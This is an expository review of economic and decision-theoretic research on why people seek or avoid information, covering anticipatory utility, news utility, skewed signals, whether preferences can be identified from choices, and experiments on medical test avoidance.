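Some false beliefs may exist because they are pleasant. In Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's 2005 theory of optimal expectations, people hold the beliefs that best balance the pleasure of anticipation against the quality of their decisions. Chen (2013) explains in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic* that this usually produces some optimism, because a small bias makes anticipation noticeably more pleasant but does little harm to decisions that were already close to optimal.

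For example, suppose overstating the chance of good health by ε adds 0.4ε to a person's utility through anticipation and subtracts ε² through worse decisions. A bias of 0.01 adds 0.004 and subtracts 0.0001. The best bias is 0.2, which adds 0.08 and subtracts 0.04. A learner that treats this bias only as an error will correct it and take away a pleasure the person values more than the better decisions.

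The theory is worse at explaining why people avoid news. Chen reports a proof by Ran Spiegler that people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model are never averse to information, because messages that leave some doubt do not change the beliefs they have chosen. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so a man who has persuaded himself that he has no chance of carrying the gene will still believe it after a doctor finds a tremor, and he has no reason to avoid the doctor. Spiegler also showed that adding an option can change how such people choose between the options they already had, which makes their preferences hard to infer from their choices.

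Chen describes an experiment by Guy Mayraz that also counts against the idea that people trade pleasant beliefs against good decisions. If they did, they should become more realistic when mistakes have worse consequences. Participants studied a chart and predicted the future price of an asset. Everyone earned a bonus for accuracy, but some also gained if the price was high and others if it was low. Those who gained from a high price predicted higher prices, and larger bonuses for accuracy did not shrink the bias.

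Chen adds the pain of disappointment to the theory. High hopes feel good now but make a bad result hurt more, so people become optimists when their real chances are good and pessimists when those chances are poor. In this version, confident people want news early, while less confident people prefer to stay uninformed. Beliefs may also change as the result gets closer. Chen cites a study in which students were optimistic a month before an exam but pessimistic while waiting for their grades. A fixed mistake about their ability would not produce this change.

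### Errors in estimated value

The December 2025 paper *Subjective functions* derives both seeking and avoiding information from mistaken estimates, without giving the agent feelings about the future. At each step, the agent compares what it gets and what it now expects with what it expected before. The prediction error is

δ_t = R_t + γV̂_{t+1} − V̂_t,

where R is reward and V̂ is the agent's estimate of future value. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these errors, giving the error at step t a weight of γ^t. Every estimate after the first appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these estimates cancel. What remains is

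U = V − V̂,

the true value of an option minus the agent's initial estimate of it. The agent is drawn to options it underestimates and avoids options it overestimates.

Suppose the coin flip for the dinner is worth 5 whenever the woman hears the result, and she correctly estimates the value of hearing it at the door as 5. If she estimates the value of hearing it tonight as 4, hearing tonight has a U of 1, and she asks to hear. If she estimates that value as 6, hearing tonight has a U of −1, and she would rather wait.

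The paper applies this to pigeons. In an experiment from 1974, they could choose a light that always led to food, or an option that showed a green or red light and led to food half of the time. They preferred the second option, although it halved their food, but only when the color showed whether food was coming. The paper suggests that the delay before the food makes pigeons underestimate its value. It suggests the opposite error in people who avoid genetic tests, because they tend to underestimate their risk.

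The theory can fit different behaviors by changing the direction of the error, so a fair test has to measure people's estimates separately. The paper also suggests that agents put off disappointments and hurry pleasant surprises, but in the formula the intermediate estimates cancel, so moving the news to another date does not change U. An agent prefers one date only if it misjudges the two options by different amounts.

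Experience should help separate this theory from anticipatory utility. As the woman's estimates become accurate, U shrinks to zero, so after enough coin flips she should stop caring about when she hears the result. If she instead enjoys looking forward to a dinner she knows she has won, she should keep asking.

### Goals and irrationality

Each of these explanations assumes some connection between what people want and what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on that assumption. The paper divides a person into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, and for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, even if only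 by ignoring the reward function.

The man's refusals therefore fit a man who wants to avoid the test and does what he wants. They also fit one who wants the test but always does the opposite of what he wants, and one who has no preference and refuses by reflex. A more troubling pair is a man who chooses rationally and gives great weight to dread, and a man who would be better off with the test by his own standards but flinches from unpleasant subjects. If the flinch matches the dread in every situation, the two men always choose alike, even though an assistant should leave the first alone and encourage the second to take the test.

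In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the analyst could tell two people apart by watching them somewhere else. That does not help here, because the planner covers every situation. Preferring simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any such program already contains the person's behavior, so a few more lines can turn it into a planner that ignores rewards, or reverse both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of human bias is probably longer, since it must specify details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

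They argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the behavior it produces. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the crudest cases, but not mixtures of them. Looking inside the person is more promising. A poker player may call a bet to win money, or because she is attracted to her opponent and hopes to lose to him. An observer could tell which from the calculations in her head, but would first have to know what those calculations mean. Similarly, the brain scans of people who dreaded electric shocks do not show whether the dread belongs to their goals or to their biases.

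The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* holds that even when two accounts of a person's preferences predict the same choices, it matters which is true. The post accepts that in physics either of two theories with identical predictions will do, but an assistant has to act on one account of what the man wants.

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree, as the judges of the simulated walker did. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which they cannot have learned from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough to tell wishes from mistakes.

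*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a person weighs two kinds of mistake. It proves that an observer can recover the exact trade-off even from someone who does not decide optimally, and that this is easier when the right decision is less certain. The man's choice between working and retiring shows why uncertainty helps. He loses 4 by retiring while healthy and 3 by working while ill, so he should retire once his risk passes 4/7, or 57%. If the analyst saw him decide only when his risk was close to 0% or 100%, almost any trade-off would fit. Seeing his decisions at 50% and 60% would narrow it down. The analyst still has to assume that he is trying to avoid mistakes, because a man with the opposite wishes who always acted against them would retire at the same point.

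## What choices among information sources can and cannot reveal

Most of the rival explanations are consistent with people's choices about when things happen. Choices about when to hear news can rule out many of them at once, because every form of discounting makes the same prediction about news a person cannot use.

### News that a person cannot use

Suppose again that a coin flip decides whether the woman gets her French dinner next week. She can hear the result tonight or at the restaurant door, and she has nothing to prepare in between. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems*, study people whose total utility is a sum of separate amounts for separate dates. To such a person, a stream of news is worth

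W = Σ E[V_t(x_t)].

Here x_t is the person's belief at date t, and V_t(x) is the most they can expect to get from that date if they believe x, including the weight they give to the date. If they have no decision to make, V_t(x) is the average of what they will get in each state, weighted by x, so it is linear in x. Because posteriors average out to the prior, the expected value of V_t(x_t) is V_t(prior), whatever the signal and whenever it comes.

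The argument holds whether the weights fall exponentially or hyperbolically, drop sharply after today, or rise above 1. It also holds under time inconsistency, because a present-biased person refuses news only to influence a later choice, and the woman has no later choice to make. If she would pay $2 to hear tonight, or $2 not to, none of these explanations can account for her choice.

Choices among information sources cannot reveal linear savoring either. Duraj and He (2019) point out in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* that its average in each period is the same under every information structure. Anticipatory feelings affect these choices only when they are nonlinear in beliefs, with convex feelings leading people to seek news and concave feelings leading them to avoid it.

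Discounters do care about the timing of news they can use. Whitmeyer and Williams prove that getting such news earlier never leaves them worse off, and that those who give later dates less weight prefer to gamble on when it arrives. Suppose a weather forecast helps with a decision the woman makes on each of three days, and is worth 1 on each day she has it. With γ = 0.9, getting it on day 2 is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 to her. A coin flip between day 1 and day 3 is worth 0.5 × 2.71 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 1.76, so she takes the gamble. If her weights instead rise by 10% a day, day 2 is worth 2.31 and the gamble 2.26, so she chooses day 2. An analyst could use this choice to tell falling weights from rising ones without asking about treats.

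### Opposite hopes, same choices

A person's strict preference about useless news shows that something other than discounting affects the choice. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) prove in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* that, in the usual model, even a longer series of such choices would not show what the person wants to believe.

In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, a person who holds belief x gets utility u(x), updates by Bayes' rule, and picks the signal with the highest average u over the posteriors. The model can also cover later actions if u(x) is defined as the best the person can do while believing x. It therefore includes ordinary decision makers as a special case. Eliaz and Spiegler note that their results also hold for Kreps-Porteus preferences.

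Suppose two patients each have one of two illnesses. One shortens life but leaves it comfortable, and the other allows a long life with severe disability. Let p be the chance of the life-shortening illness. The first patient prefers a short, comfortable life and has utility u(p) = 2p − p². The second prefers a long life with disability and has utility v(p) = −p − p².

| Chance of the short illness | First patient (u) | Second patient (v) |
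|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | −2 |

The patients hope for opposite results, yet they rank every signal in the same way:

1. At every belief, v is lower than u by 3p.
2. Under any signal, the posteriors average out to the prior. The second patient's average is therefore lower than the first's by three times the prior, whichever signal they choose.
3. Subtracting the same number from every option leaves the ranking unchanged.

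The first patient gets utility 2p − p² without news and p on average from learning the truth, a loss of p(1 − p). The second gets −p − p² without news and −2p on average from the truth, which is the same loss. At even odds, both lose 0.25 from learning the truth and 0.04 from a vaguer test that moves p to 75% four times in ten and to 33% otherwise. Their choices show how much they dislike changes in their beliefs but not which illness they dread, so a doctor who wants to know which result to break gently has to ask them.

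Eliaz and Spiegler prove in their first proposition that an analyst can choose any fixed amount for each state, multiply it by that state's probability, and add the results to the utility function without changing any choice between signals. This holds for any number of states.

The same problem arises without emotions. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, shows that a finite number of rankings of signals can identify which actions an ordinary decision maker would ever take, and at which beliefs, but not payoffs that depend only on the state. If carrying the gene made working and retiring each worth 100 more to the man at risk of Huntington's disease, he would rather carry it. He would still value every test exactly as he did in the earlier example. Rankings also cannot identify the scale of utility, but Whitmeyer shows that a few measurements of how much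 better one signal is than another can.

The gap matters little for the French dinner, because the woman's ordinary choices already show that she would rather win than lose. For the blood test, there may be no ordinary choice to consult, because nobody can choose their genes.

### Attitudes that change with the odds

Eliaz and Spiegler's other two propositions concern patterns of choice that seem to come from anticipation but that the model cannot produce. One example is a patient who wants the most accurate test available when he is fairly sure he is healthy, and the least accurate when he is fairly sure he is ill. To see why the model cannot produce this pattern, let p be his chance of being healthy.

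1. By the first proposition, the analyst can adjust u so that being certain of health and being certain of illness are both worth 0, without changing any choice. Learning the truth is then worth 0 at every prior.
2. Suppose the patient is 95% sure he is healthy. A test warns everyone who is ill and, by mistake, about 2% of those who are healthy. There is 1 chance in 14 that it warns him, which would leave him 30% sure of his health. Otherwise he becomes certain that he is healthy.
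3. This test is worth u(0.3)/14 to him. If he would rather have the truth, u(0.3) cannot be above 0.
4. With more or fewer false alarms and a prior close enough to certainty, the same argument applies to every belief between 0 and 1. So u is never above 0.
5. No signal can then be worth more than 0 at any prior, and the truth is always at least as good as anything else, even when he is almost sure he is ill.

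By the same steps in reverse, someone who likes every other signal at least as much as the one that reveals the truth when close to certainty must do so at every prior. The proposition also rules out Eliaz and Spiegler's example of a manager who consults his advisers when he is fairly sure what they will say but avoids them when he is in doubt. Earlier applications of the model to patients and doctors avoided this difficulty because they involved only one prior at a time.

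However, the result has a narrow scope. Suppose a patient's belief p that he is healthy is worth p(1 − p)(0.5 − p), so certainty either way is worth 0. At 90%, his belief is worth −0.036, so he would rather know the truth than learn nothing. At 10%, it is worth 0.036, so he would rather learn nothing. If an analyst offered only these two options, the patient's preference would reverse with the odds. The model could still fit this reversal because the truth is not his favorite option at 90%. He would prefer a test that either makes him certain he is healthy or leaves him 20% sure of it, which is worth 0.006. To show that the model fails, the analyst must offer vague tests as well as exact ones.

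The remaining proposition is about biased sources. Consider a reader who thinks the left is probably right about some question. She prefers a left-biased newspaper, which prints all the evidence for the left but only part of the evidence for the right, to one that prints everything. She also prefers the complete newspaper to one with the opposite bias. Suppose she has these preferences whenever she thinks the left is more likely than not to be right, and that each biased newspaper suppresses a fifth of the evidence against the side it favors.

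Suppose each paper reports a single verdict. The left-wing paper always reports "left" when the left is right, and reports "left" a fifth of the time when the left is wrong. A reader who is 60% confident that the left is right moves to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.08) = 88% if she sees "left". If she sees "right", she knows that the left is wrong. We again set u to 0 at both certainties, so she can prefer this paper to the complete one only if u(0.88) is above 0.

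If she starts at 97.4% and reads the right-wing paper, a report of "left" makes her certain. The paper sometimes reports "right" even when the left is correct, so that report lowers her belief only to 88%. She can prefer the complete paper only if u(0.88) is below 0. No function can meet both conditions, so no u fits her choices at all priors. Many functions would fit her choices at 60% alone, so a learner that observed only those choices would not detect the problem.

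Intuition misleads here because a friendlier bias makes the pleasant verdict more likely but also less convincing to a reader who knows about the bias and follows Bayes' rule.

### Three ways to repair the model

Eliaz and Spiegler consider three changes to the model, object to two and recommend the third. They do not conclude that people have no feelings about their beliefs.

One option is to give up expected utility, so that the person no longer weights the utility of each posterior by its probability. Economists usually justify such theories by conditions on how people choose among lotteries. But Bayes' rule turns signals into lotteries over posteriors nonlinearly, and Eliaz and Spiegler doubt that any of the familiar conditions would still look natural when applied to signals. The analyst would then have little reason to choose one formula over another.

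Another option is to let utility depend on the prior as well as the posterior. Hearing that the risk is 30% may relieve someone who feared 50% but upset someone who expected 5%. The value of learning the truth can then vary with the prior, which fits both the patient and the newspaper reader. But today's prior is the posterior from earlier information, so it isn't clear where the person's starting point comes from. Choices between signals also couldn't show whether someone would rather go from 50% to 30% or from 5% to 30%, because people don't choose their priors. Nor could those choices distinguish the two patients with opposite hopes.

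Eliaz and Spiegler prefer to give up Bayes' rule. In their example, a person treats every test as if it were conclusive. Suppose both patients do this, starting from even odds. A test that indicates the short illness 30% of the time is worth 0.3 to the first patient, who gets 0.75 without it and therefore refuses. It is worth 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 to the second patient, who gets −0.75 without it and therefore accepts. Their choices now differ because their beliefs no longer average out to the prior. The analyst can also infer u from choices. If the first patient is indifferent between no test and one that indicates the short illness 75% of the time, u(0.5) must be 0.75.

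The difficulty is that the analyst must know how the person misreads the evidence. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, shows how to infer this from choices too, by offering information together with different sets of later actions. His example is an investor who likes to believe the market is doing well. If she sees a moderately good balance, she will talk herself into thinking it is excellent and invest too much. She might therefore want to look only if an algorithm has already fixed what she will do at each balance. Her wish to restrict herself shows that she expects to distort the news, and the actions she wants to rule out show in which direction.

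A present-biased investor might also want the algorithm. Salonia's theory attributes an investor's temptation to pleasant beliefs, rather than to present bias, by assuming that the temptation disappears when the news is exactly what she hoped for, since she then has nothing to distort. If she still wants to restrict herself after the best possible news, the theory is wrong about her. The theory also requires her to foresee her own wishful thinking, which people who are good at deceiving themselves may not do.

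### Telling someone else

Another solution keeps Bayes' rule but has someone else receive the information. People cannot expect evidence to move their own beliefs on average, but they can expect it to move someone else's. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that when two people have different priors, each expects evidence to bring the other closer to their own view on average. Each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer still, and conclusive evidence to bring them all the way.

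Suppose one of the two patients puts the chance of the short illness at 50%, while his brother puts it at 20%. A scan identifies either illness correctly 80% of the time. If it indicates the short illness, the brother's estimate rises to 50%, and if it indicates the other one, his estimate falls to 6%. The patient thinks the two results are equally likely, so he expects his brother's estimate to average 28% after the scan. The brother thinks the first result has a probability of only 32%, so he expects his estimate to average 20%. If the doctor instead tells the brother which illness it is, the patient expects his brother's estimate to average 50%.

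The doctor now asks each patient whether to tell his brother the truth while the patient stays uninformed. Suppose each patient wants his brother to have the feelings he would want for himself. The first patient's u gives 0.36 if the brother stays at 20% and 0.5 on average if he learns the truth, so this patient says yes. The second patient's v gives −0.24 and −1 for the same two cases, so he says no. The doctor can tell from these answers which illness each patient hopes for, even though the two patients made identical choices for themselves.

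The analyst can check this with a brother whose belief starts at 80%. The first patient should want him not to know, and the second should want him to know. Someone who believes in openness would want him to know in both cases. The check fails if the brother starts at 50%, like the patient, because the patient then expects no average change in the brother's belief, and the two patients again choose alike.

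The method assumes that the patient has no practical reason to inform or mislead his brother, and that he does not change his mind when he hears that his brother disagrees. It also reveals only what the patient wants his brother to believe, and he may want his brother to be hopeful while preferring to expect the worst himself.

People seem to reason about others in roughly the required way. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) found that people expect evidence to move others toward the predictor's view when priors differ, and not to move them on average when priors match. But these predictions barely changed with the quality of the evidence. An analyst should therefore ask whether to tell the brother at all, rather than how exact the information should be.

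### When the truth is also useful

Most medical news is useful as well as upsetting. Suppose each illness has its own treatment, and choosing the wrong one causes a loss of L = 0.75. A patient who does not know the truth picks the treatment for the more likely illness and is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Learning the truth removes that risk but still causes an emotional loss of p(1 − p), which is the same for both patients.

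| Chance of the short illness | Practical gain from the truth | Emotional cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.25 | Learns |
| 90% | 0.075 | 0.09 | Avoids |

The patients want to know the truth if p is between 25% and 75%, and would rather not know otherwise. This pattern fits Eliaz and Spiegler's model. When p is 90%, a patient most prefers no news, but would still choose a test that reveals the truth over a vague one that might leave him at even odds, where choosing a treatment is hardest.

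A patient with no feelings about the result could behave in the same way. If getting the truth requires a tedious trip to the hospital that lowers his utility by 0.1875, he will go when 0.75 times his chance of choosing wrongly exceeds that amount, which also happens between 25% and 75%. A learner that observes only the odds each patient faces and whether he goes to the hospital cannot tell tedium from dread, however many patients it observes.

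Willingness to pay not to be told distinguishes a patient who has feelings about the result from one who only dislikes the trip to get it. Suppose the hospital already has the result, so no trip is needed, and the doctor will read it out in one sentence unless the patient pays to prevent it. A patient who only disliked the trip is glad to listen, since the news is free and may help. At 90%, a patient with feelings about the result would pay up to 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015 not to hear it.

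That is a small sum, so the offer would work better where the news has less practical use. If there were no treatment to choose, the patient would pay up to 0.09 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%. The analyst should also fix any later choices in advance, because a present-biased person might pay not to hear the news in order to control their own later choices.

The accuracy of the test people choose gives another clue. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, work out when people with anticipatory feelings prefer partial information to both the truth and ignorance. For the patients at even odds, a test that is right 87.5% of the time causes an emotional loss of 0.141 and leaves an expected loss of 0.094 from choosing the wrong treatment. The total is 0.234, compared with 0.25 for learning the truth and 0.375 for no test, and no other test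 has a lower total.

A patient who minds only the trip would never ask for a less accurate test on arriving at the hospital, but one who finds detailed results tiring to understand might. If the effort of understanding a test rose with its accuracy in the same way as the emotional burden, both explanations would again predict the same choice of test. The patient's willingness to pay for silence would still tell them apart, as long as listening took no effort.

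### News in installments

A patient who pays to avoid information may dread living with a bad belief, or may dread the moment of hearing bad news. Anticipatory utility depends on the level of a belief and lasts as long as the person holds it. Utility could instead depend on changes in belief, so that good news brings brief pleasure and bad news brief pain. Economists call this news utility, and it is a version of the repair in which utility depends on the prior.

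Duraj and He study what happens when such feelings have diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a piece of news twice as large has less than twice the effect. Splitting good news into smaller pieces then makes it feel better overall, and splitting bad news makes it feel worse, so a person should want to hear good news bit by bit and bad news all at once.

One of their examples is a debate that candidate A wins only by avoiding a gaffe. Suppose the debate has two halves and A has an even chance of getting through each without one, so A wins with probability 25%. Viewers can watch live or read the result afterward. Suppose also that a rise of x in the probability of the result they want gives them a utility of √x and a fall of x gives them −2√x, so losses count double.

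For a supporter of A, watching live means a 25% chance of two pieces of good news, a 25% chance of good news followed by bad, and a 50% chance of bad news immediately. A supporter of B has the opposite experiences. The table compares the average utility of these supporters with that of viewers whose utility depends on the level of their belief at halftime. Those viewers' utility is given by the concave function 2x − x², where x is the probability of the result they want.

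| | Watches live | Reads the result |
|---|---|---|
| Feels changes, supports A | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Feels changes, supports B | −0.43 | −0.06 |
| Feels levels, supports A | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Feels levels, supports B | 0.88 | 0.94 |

People who react to changes in their beliefs watch live if they support A, because they get small pieces of good news along the way. If they support B, they wait for the result, because watching would bring them small pieces of bad news. People with concave anticipatory utility wait for the result whichever side they support.

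Duraj and He prove that this contrast is general. Supporters of B who feel changes with diminishing sensitivity always prefer to learn only the result, if losses matter at least as much as gains. Supporters of A prefer to watch live unless losses matter far more than gains. The choice does not depend on which side a person supports if they have weakly concave anticipatory utility, if their feelings about changes are proportional to the size of the change, or if they enjoy suspense and surprise for their own sake. Duraj and He therefore propose an experiment in which a series of events decides between two prizes. The odds stay the same, but the better prize goes with success in some trials and with failure in others. If people will pay more to avoid the running commentary when success brings the worse prize, they feel changes.

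The proof leaves out one kind of anticipation, in which utility is convex at low beliefs and concave at high ones, as it might be for someone who finds faint hopes painful but enjoys good odds. A supporter of A starts at 25%, where utility is convex, and watches, while a supporter of B starts at 75%, where it is concave, and waits. Feelings about levels can therefore produce the same switch as feelings about changes, so the proposed experiment cannot tell them apart on its own.

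Duraj and He also show that someone with only anticipatory utility can do no better than to get news in the first period and then hear nothing more until the end. Suppose the result of a lottery is already in a sealed envelope, and a person could receive one clue a day for five days. Their feelings over the week are a weighted average of their feelings each day, so at least one day must be as good as the average or better. If they instead received on Monday all the clues they would have had by that day, and no more after that, they would do at least as well over the week. This is true for any anticipatory utility that keeps the same shape all week. Someone who prefers a clue a day to every such plan must care about something besides the level of their beliefs.

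The opposite test gives the whole result in a single message and varies when it arrives. In Duraj and He's model, people do not care whether they hear on Monday or on Friday, because their belief jumps by the same amount either way. Someone with curved anticipatory utility would prefer one day to the other, and this preference should be stronger if the wait is longer.

A free lottery ticket can also separate the two. Duraj and He show that a person who feels changes in their chances, and hates losses enough, may turn down a 1% chance of a prize if they would learn the result gradually. The likely disappointment outweighs the small hope of winning. Someone who savors higher chances more than lower ones would always take the ticket, since their believed chance of winning can never fall below the zero they would have without it.

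### Skewed signals

Even within a single message, the possible good and bad news can differ in likelihood and strength. A positively skewed signal occasionally gives decisive good news and otherwise mildly bad news, while a negatively skewed signal occasionally gives decisive bad news and otherwise mildly good news. Suppose a person starts with a 50% chance of a good outcome. A positively skewed test might raise this to 100% a third of the time and otherwise lower it to 25%, while a negatively skewed test might lower it to 0% a third of the time and otherwise raise it to 75%.

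Both tests move beliefs by the same amount on average, so the two patients with opposite hopes, whose curves bend equally at every belief, would be indifferent between them. Other people may prefer one test to the other. For someone with anticipatory utility of √p, which bends most at low beliefs, no test is worth 0.71, the positively skewed test 0.67, the negatively skewed test 0.58 and the truth 0.5. If each test also had a practical benefit of 0.05, this person would take the positively skewed test but refuse the negatively skewed one and the truth. Choices involving skewed tests thus show where along the scale of beliefs a person's feelings change fastest, which a choice between the truth and nothing cannot show.

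Feelings about changes favor the opposite skew. Suppose the person has the same utility for gains and losses as the debate viewers, takes one of the tests first and learns the truth later. The negatively skewed test is then worth −0.18, hearing everything at the end −0.35 and the positively skewed test −0.79. With the negatively skewed test, good news comes in two parts and the worst news often comes all at once. Duraj and He find the same pattern when they calculate the best way to spread news over five periods for someone who weighs losses one and a half times as much as gains. If the outcome is good, the person's belief rises from 50% to 56%, 63%, 72%, 83% and finally 100%. If the outcome is bad, the belief follows the same path until a single piece of bad news ends the rise.

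A preference for negatively skewed information does not prove that someone gets utility from changes in their beliefs, because an anticipatory utility function that curves most at high beliefs would also produce it. *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences* (Dillenberger and Raymond) covers a class of preferences that allows utility from both the level of beliefs and changes in them, and gives conditions on choices that identify when only the level matters. Testing those conditions takes many choices by the same person. *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* (Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond) reports a strong preference for positive skew, while Duraj and He cite another experiment that found the reverse.

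Skewed signals may be most useful with people who refuse to learn anything. The University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* reports that almost everyone who rejected highly accurate sources also rejected negatively skewed ones, but many accepted positively skewed ones. If all the sources take equal time and effort to consult, that burden cannot explain the difference, since it applies to all of them equally. A clinic could similarly offer the man who declines his blood test a preliminary test that can rule out the gene but never confirm it.

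## What experiments and field data show about seeking and refusing information

### Refusing medical news

Masatlioglu and colleagues made a similar offer to 626 people aged 40 or over, but for Alzheimer's disease instead of Huntington's. Everyone carries two copies of the APOE gene. One variant lowers the risk of Alzheimer's and another raises it. Participants said whether they would take a saliva test for the protective variant, one for the risky variant, and one that revealed both copies. Of the participants, 28% refused the full test, 29% refused the test for the risky variant, and 24% refused the test for the protective variant. Among those who refused the full test, 19% would take the test for the protective variant but only 4% would take the test for the risky one.

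Effort does not explain the difference, because all three tests need the same saliva sample. Usefulness doesn't either, since the test for the risky variant is probably the more useful of the two. But nobody took a test. Also, only 5% to 10% of people carry the protective variant, so a negative result would tell most people very little, and some may have accepted that test for this reason.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 92 studies, with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. Nearly one in three avoided medical information or were likely to. According to Healthcare in Europe, the share was 41% for Alzheimer's disease, 40% for Huntington's, 32% for HIV, 29% for cancer and 24% for diabetes.

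Avoidance is highest for the two incurable brain diseases. Dread would produce this order, but so would a dislike of appointments, because a diagnosis is worth less when doctors can do less about the disease. The figures also combine several kinds of behavior, from refusing a test to ignoring a leaflet, and include people who only seemed likely to avoid information. That may be why the avoidance figure for Huntington's is only 40%, even though more than 80% of people at risk don't ask for the test.

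*Subjective functions* cites a finding by Oster and colleagues that people at risk of Huntington's also tend to underestimate their risk. Optimists may see little point in a test. But people who dread the disease may avoid the test to protect their optimism, and people who avoid it because of insurance may stay optimistic because nothing has corrected them. To tell whether optimism causes avoidance or results from it, an analyst would have to measure people's beliefs before they decide whether to be tested.

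Experiments can remove some of the practical reasons for refusing information. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, drew blood from 194 people, mostly students, and offered to test it for two herpes viruses, the relatively mild HSV-1 and the more severe HSV-2. Participants could give up $10 to have a test or $10 to avoid it.

| | Gave up $10 to be tested | Gave up $10 to avoid the test |
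|---|---|---|
| HSV-1 | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| HSV-2 | 25.3% | 11.9% |

Participants faced the same needle whether or not they received a result, so the needle cannot explain why anyone paid to avoid one. Steep discounting cannot explain it either, because it never gives people a reason to avoid free information. Even so, participants who were less patient about money were more likely to avoid the HSV-2 test, which makes sense if they were weighing immediate dread against later health benefits.

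The comparison between the two viruses is weaker evidence. The abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* reports that people were three times as likely to avoid the HSV-2 test, but in the full sample they were only 1.8 times as likely, a gap of 5.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9. The threefold figure probably comes from the half of the participants who faced the herpes tests before a separate lottery task.

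The reasons people give are mixed too. Of 25 participants who paid to avoid a test, 15 said in a survey that they would like to know whether they had herpes. Perhaps they chose carelessly, meant to get tested some other time, or did not want to find out in an economics laboratory. Of the other ten, nine said a positive result would cause them unnecessary stress, five worried that other people would find out, and four did not want to feel responsible for infecting anyone.

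Ganguly and Tasoff also asked people when they would want a test for a fictional disease, in a milder and a more severe version. Average fear on a seven-point scale rose from 4.4 for the milder version to 6.1 for the severe one, but the share who would avoid the test did not rise (16% for the milder version and 15% for the severe one). Some people would delay the test longer when the disease was worse, as dread predicts.

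### Envelopes and colored balls

The 194 participants in the herpes experiment also received two sealed envelopes, one with a 10% chance of containing $10 and the other with a 10% chance of containing $100. They would open both at the end of the session, about 30 minutes later, but could pay 50 cents to open one immediately. About 43% paid to open the $100 envelope early, and 17% paid to open the $10 one. In Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014), Tasoff explains that the larger prize was more exciting to think about.

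Convex savoring fits this explanation. With the earlier formula A(m) = m²/50, hearing the result early is worth 100 times as much when the prize is ten times as large. But participants could also give up 50 cents to keep an envelope closed until the end. For the $100 envelope, 25% did so, compared with 36% for the $10 one. People with concave savoring would want to wait, but they should be at least as willing to pay to do so when the prize is larger. Perhaps the larger prize made some of them too curious to wait.

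Masatlioglu and colleagues used a lottery to test whether people prefer positively skewed news even when it is useless and no less informative than the alternative. Each of 700 participants had a 50% chance of winning $10. An experimenter rolled a die in front of them and covered it with a cup, which someone lifted at the end of the session. Before then, a computer that had the result could show each person a red or black ball as a clue.

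With the positively skewed clue, winners saw a red ball half the time and losers always saw a black one. A red ball therefore meant a certain win, and a black ball lowered the chance of winning from 50% to 33%. The negatively skewed clue was the mirror image, so a black ball meant a certain loss and a red ball raised the chance of winning to 67%. The screen displayed these probabilities, so errors in applying Bayes' rule are unlikely to explain people's choices.

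For each type of clue, a separate group of 57 to 79 people chose between that clue and a useless one. The researchers then asked participants how much money they would need to accept the option they had rejected. The premium in the table is the average of these amounts, counted as negative for people who preferred the useless clue.

| Clue | Share who preferred it to a useless one | Average premium |
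|---|---|---|
| Full result | 70% | 7.6 cents |
| Positively skewed | 87% | 24.2 cents |
| Balanced | 81% | 16.3 cents |
| Negatively skewed | 72% | 11.3 cents |

The three partial clues are about equally informative because their posteriors have the same variance. When another group chose between the two skewed clues, 79% took the positively skewed one. Noise does not explain this preference. In a second experiment, 250 people answered five questions each, and those who preferred positive skew in one question tended to prefer it in the others. Fewer than 5% were indifferent. Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis on the original data and confirmed the results in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*.

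Several theories in which people react to changes in their beliefs do not fit these findings. At even odds, Kőszegi and Rabin's model of news utility and Ely, Frankel and Kamenica's model of suspense or surprise both predict that people will be indifferent between mirror-image clues. The version of news utility with diminishing sensitivity, which Duraj and He study, predicted a preference for negative skew in the earlier example.

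However, the majority could make the same choices without anticipatory feelings. A person with Kreps-Porteus preferences and φ(m) = m³ values the full result at 0.5, the positively skewed clue at 0.28, the negatively skewed clue at 0.22 and no clue at 0.125. Epstein-Zin preferences take this form when ρ is three times η. This person wants early news and likes positive skew only because of their attitudes to risk and uneven consumption.

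But someone with those preferences would never turn down the full result, and 30% of participants did. Only 13% turned down the positively skewed clue. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that the minority who refused the full result fit a utility function that is concave below a person's starting belief and convex above it, if a fall in belief hurts more than an equal rise pleases. These people dislike bad news enough to refuse most clues, but they will risk slightly bad news for a chance to learn for certain that they have won.

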